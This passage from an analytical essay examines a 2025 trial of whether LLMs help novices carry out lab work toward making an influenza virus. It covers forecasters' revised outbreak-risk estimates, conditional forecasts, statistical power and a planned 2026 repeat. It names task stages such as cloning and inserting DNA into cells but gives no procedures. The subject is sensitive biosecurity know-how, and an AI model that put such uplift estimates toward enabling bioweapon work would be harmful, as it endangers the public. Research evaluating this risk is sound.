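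The respondents had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's result before they revised their estimates. The new estimates fell within a much narrower range, and Parry and colleagues credit both the forecasts and the result with building this consensus. The survey cannot separate the effects of the two. Someone who had said 1 percent and learned that the median was 0.3 percent would have had a reason to lower their estimate even if the trial had never taken place.

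The direction of the changes suggests that the trial had some effect. If forecasters had only been moving closer to the group, those below the median would have moved up and those above it down, which should have produced roughly as many increases as decreases. Instead, there were nearly three times as many decreases. This argument fails if people with very low estimates are less willing to change them than people with high ones, which is possible.

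To separate the two influences, organizers could show every forecaster the trial's result, and show the other forecasts to only a randomly chosen half. Researchers could also use AI forecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard on which four leading AI models regularly estimate various risks, including the risk of human-caused epidemics. The institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark. Researchers could ask such a model the same question twice, with and without a new trial's result, and withhold other forecasts both times. The result would have to be one that was not in the model's training data.

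The dashboard's figures can't be compared directly with the survey's. One of the dashboard's thresholds is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, and far more outbreaks could cause $220 billion in damage than the survey's $1 trillion.

### Does accuracy about the trial say anything about risk?

Before learning the result, the 15 most accurate forecasters had a median risk estimate of 0.18 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for the full group. Their median fell to 0.10 percent in the follow-up. Their risk estimates would deserve more weight if forecasters who understood the trial also understood the wider danger.

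With so few people, the difference between 0.18 and 0.3 percent could easily be chance. The standard 95 percent interval for the median of similar forecasters runs from the fourth-lowest to the fourth-highest of the 15 answers, about 0.01 to 0.7 percent. The accurate forecasters also disagreed with one another almost as widely as the others did. Two-thirds of the accurate group were superforecasters, who tend to give low numbers, so any real difference may reflect only that tendency.

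### What other results would have meant

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the outbreak risk given particular results from a hypothetical 2026 repeat of the trial with newer models. If only 5 percent of the LLM arm completed the core tasks, the median estimate was 0.3 percent. At 25 percent success, with the internet arm still at 5 percent, it was 0.7 percent. At 50 percent success it was 1.3 percent, close to the 1.5 percent that experts in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* had given for a set of hypothetical LLM capabilities.

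Forecasters thus thought that five times as much success would mean a little over twice the risk. If all the risk came from novices with LLMs, and nothing else changed, five times as many capable novices should mean five times the risk. The smaller increase would make sense if about a third of the risk rose in proportion to novices' success and the rest came from other sources, such as accidents and trained biologists. The 50 percent scenario gives nearly the same share. This is a rough reading of group medians, but it fits a definition of risk that includes laboratory leaks.

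Most forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks was strongly correlated with the ability to make influenza virus over several months. After seeing the result, they lowered their forecasts of novices' ability to produce a virus by much more than they lowered their estimates of outbreak risk. Their doubts were mainly about how much the number of outbreaks would rise if more people had that ability.

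The three conditional estimates also limit what a forecaster can consistently believe today, because today's estimate should be their probability-weighted average. The table uses invented probabilities for an invented forecaster who accepts the survey's three conditional medians and assumes that a repeat can have only the three corresponding results.

| Success in the LLM arm of a repeat | Risk if this happens | Probability before the 2025 result | Probability after it |
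|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 40% | 85% |
| 25% | 0.7% | 40% | 12% |
| 50% | 1.3% | 20% | 3% |
| **Consistent estimate of the risk** | | **0.66%** | **0.38%** |

The first estimate is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1.3 = 0.66. The 2025 result cuts this estimate by more than 40 percent solely by making a successful repeat seem less likely. The forecaster would still draw the same conclusion from a successful repeat if one occurred.

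The actual medians are less consistent than this. Before the result, the median forecaster expected 27 percent of the LLM arm to succeed in 2025, and presumably at least as many in 2026. Combined with the survey's conditional estimates, those expectations imply a risk of about 0.7 percent, but the median forecast was 0.3 percent. The follow-up median of 0.2 percent is lower than all three conditional estimates, so no probabilities assigned to the three conditions could produce it.

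Some of this may come from combining the medians of different people. The form of the question may also contribute, because someone asked to estimate the risk at 5, 25 and 50 percent success can see that the answers are supposed to differ, and may spread them out more than they would if the results really came in. In that case, a real finding of 25 percent success would raise risk estimates by less than the survey suggests. Comparing each person's conditional estimates with the revision they actually made would show whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would.

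A forecaster who now puts the risk at 0.2 percent can still be consistent by lowering the conditional estimates. If the ratios between those estimates stay the same and the probabilities are those in the last column, the estimates become about 0.16, 0.37 and 0.69 percent. Another result near 5 percent should then lower the risk estimate only from 0.2 to 0.16 percent, because the forecaster already expected that result.

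### Are novices the right people to study?

A common objection to the trial is that it studied the wrong people. Trained biologists know what to ask a model and can recognize a bad answer, so they should benefit from a better model before novices do. On this view, by the time uplift among novices shows up in a trial, people with more training have already had useful help for some time.

The objection has some historical support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate training in science, and the FBI concluded that a US Army biodefense researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. The 2025 trial also supports it, though less directly, because someone with cloning experience would probably have caught some of the LLMs' bad advice about materials.

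The main reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose a country has 200 million adults with no training in biology and 200,000 with advanced training, and that the same tiny fraction of each group would attack if they could. If AI enabled an extra 10 percent of the trained group to make a dangerous virus, 20,000 more people could do so. Enabling just one in 10,000 of the untrained group would add the same number.

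That reply is a better argument for paying attention to novices than for running small trials of them. A trial with 77 people in each arm cannot detect an increase of one in 10,000. It can detect only large effects on easier tasks, and someone has to judge what those effects imply about rare successes at harder ones. Trained people also have less room to improve, since they don't need AI to complete tasks they can already do. Their gains would have to come from speed or from work outside their specialty, and a trial that counts only completed standard tasks would miss both.

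Luca Righetti, writing for METR, accepts part of the objection. He says the trial directly addressed only one kind of threat, novices doing laboratory work they could not otherwise do. But he thinks it is also informative about other threats, because models' scores in different fields tend to rise together. He wants researchers to start piloting studies of experts now, although he expects such studies to be much harder to run. Expert teams are hard to recruit, success at original research is hard to define, and the work needs stricter oversight.

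Researchers could control for some of the differences between experts by having each one do some tasks with AI and some without, as METR did with programmers. But people who are used to AI may refuse to work without it, a problem METR had in its second programming experiment.

Active Site has taken a step towards more experienced participants. It is recruiting people with a background in biology and three months of cloning experience for a separate project running from August to December 2026, according to its advertisement *Molecular Biology Associate*. They will work independently with AI tools such as Claude Code for 12 or 16 weeks. The advertisement mentions no group without AI. Unless there is one, the project can show what such people achieve with AI but not how much AI adds. Most of them will also be closer to capable students than to the senior scientists the objection is about.

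### What policymakers can take from a trial

Righetti argues that a trial deserves a leading place among several kinds of evidence but can't replace the others. He thinks the 2025 result suggests a lower current risk than most experts had inferred from written tests. He also warns that trials may underestimate what AI can do outside them, and that policymakers who relied on trials alone would then be too relaxed. (He is a senior author of the trial, and his article encourages readers to apply for jobs at Active Site, so he has an interest in more trials. The warning about their limits counts against that interest.)

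Righetti proposes running detailed trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of every new model. Companies would release models before the trial results came in and tighten the safeguards if a trial showed a problem. He says this makes sense only when a release is reversible. A company can add safeguards to a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that people have downloaded, so a warning several months after release would be of little use for those models.

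Safeguards also take months to build, so Righetti wants companies to develop them before a trial shows that they are necessary, and to decide in advance which results would require them. The conditional forecasts could help with that. Suppose a later trial finds uplift of 15 percentage points, Righetti's example. Added to the internet arm's 6.6 percent, that would put the LLM arm at about 22 percent. Interpolating between the forecasters' answers for 5 and 25 percent gives an outbreak risk of about 0.6 percent. A government could decide now, before the result is out, whether a doubling of the risk from 0.3 percent would justify new rules.

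### Forecasts for a repeat

In the follow-up, forecasters also predicted how the LLM arm would do if researchers repeated the trial. Their median forecast for 2026 was 7 percent, with the middle half between 6 and 7.5 percent. For 2030 it was 11 percent, with the middle half between 8 and 15 percent. Most had lowered their predictions after learning the 2025 result, though they still expected slow improvement.

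The forecasts for 2026 agree very closely. In an arm of 77 people, five successes make 6.5 percent and six make 7.8 percent, so only one possible result lies between 6 and 7.5 percent. If the true rate were 7 percent, chance would still produce anything from two to ten successes about 95 percent of the time. The narrow range shows agreement among forecasters who had seen the same number and each other's forecasts, but it doesn't show that they knew what a repeat would find.

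The forecast of 7 percent is probably too low for a close repeat with 2026 models. The pooled estimate from Hong and colleagues implies a success rate of 8.7 percent with mid-2025 LLMs, which is already higher than the forecast for the newer models. The forecasters seem to have started from the observed 5.2 percent and added a little for progress, without allowing for the possibility that bad luck had lowered the observed rate.

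Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models' advice on cloning has also improved since then. Correct advice might have produced about eight full successes in 2025, or about 10 percent of the LLM arm, which is nearly the rate the forecasters expect in 2030. The forecasters may have gone from overestimating what people do with AI to underestimating how fast the models improve, which is the more familiar mistake.

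### The 2026 study

A test of these forecasts may already be complete. When Active Site published the 2025 result, it committed to repeating the study, and in 2026 it advertised for two groups of novices. The advertisement *Humanities Research Fellow* describes eight weeks of laboratory work from June 26 to August 21, and *Research Protocol Technician* describes another eight weeks from September 24 to November 20. In both, people work four hours a day, with or without AI, on cloning, cell culture and inserting DNA into human cells.

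Active Site appears to have published no results from either group by early December 2026. The 2025 paper came out 180 days after the last session. With the same delay, a paper on the summer group would come out in mid-February 2027, and one covering both groups in mid-May.

The study is not the exact repeat that forecasters imagined, which makes their forecasts harder to settle. The advertisements show several differences:

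- The summer advertisement asks specifically for people with humanities backgrounds. In 2025, only 18 percent of participants came from outside science and engineering. Active Site may have recruited science students for the same group through other advertisements.
- The third task is described as inserting DNA into cells. In 2025, participants had to go further and produce a virus. If the new standard stops at the earlier stage, more people should pass.
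- Participants can earn a bonus of $230 to $2,400 on top of about $4,200 in wages. If the bonus depends on results, it could raise effort in both arms.
- Participants receive a phone as well as a laptop, which should make it easier to send a model photographs of a failing experiment.

The number of participants is also uncertain. Each advertisement mentions working alongside about 40 other people. If that is the whole group, the two groups together would provide only about 40 people per arm. If it is one of two daily shifts, each arm would have about 80, slightly more than in 2025.

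The study could still be informative even if the primary outcome is as rare as before. MATS, a fellowship program for AI safety researchers, promises fellows a "rich dataset" of chat logs, weekly notebook entries, surveys and results for each task in its project description, *Active Site*. One proposed project would use data from the 2026 study and earlier ones to predict how participants would have done with a different LLM, and check the predictions against held-out results. If this works, it would provide forecasts of later trials to compare with those of human forecasters.

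### Which results would prove the forecasts wrong

The forecast for 2026 is compatible with many results, so most outcomes would neither confirm nor refute it. Assuming the tasks are as difficult as those of 2025, the table shows how often the LLM arm would reach a number of successes that would be very unlikely if the success rate were 7 percent.

| True success rate in the LLM arm | Chance of 11 or more successes among 77 people | Chance of 7 or more among 40 |
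|---|---|---|
| 7% (forecast for 2026) | 2% | 2% |
| 11% (forecast for 2030) | 22% | 14% |
| 25% | 99% | 90% |

Eleven successes among 77 people, or 14 percent, would be strong evidence that the forecasters had been too pessimistic. Ten or fewer would practically rule out a true rate of 25 percent, the level at which they thought the outbreak risk would more than double. But a trial of this size usually can't show whether the rate has already reached the level forecast for 2030. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a rate of 11 percent from one of 7 percent would require about 290 people in the LLM arm.

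A high success rate in the LLM arm would not by itself show that AI had become more helpful. If 15 percent succeeded with LLMs and 13 percent without them, the forecast of 7 percent would be wrong mainly because novices had done better than expected, perhaps because of the bonus or an easier task. If the rates were 15 percent and 5 percent, it would be wrong because forecasters had underestimated how much LLMs help. Parry and colleagues published forecasts of repeat trials only for the LLM arm, so the comparison with the internet arm must rely on the 2025 baseline, which came from a different mix of people.

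Cloning offers a better test of the two explanations for the 2025 result, bad advice and a lack of hands-on skill. If bad advice was the main obstacle, the LLM arm should now do clearly better at cloning than the internet arm, whereas in 2025 it did slightly worse. Suppose 32 percent succeed with LLMs and 18 percent without. A trial with 77 people per arm would have about a 65 percent chance of finding that difference significant, and one with 40 per arm about a 43 percent chance. A clear lead for the LLM arm would support the bad-advice explanation, but failing to find one in a trial this small would not establish that the problem was a lack of hands-on skill.
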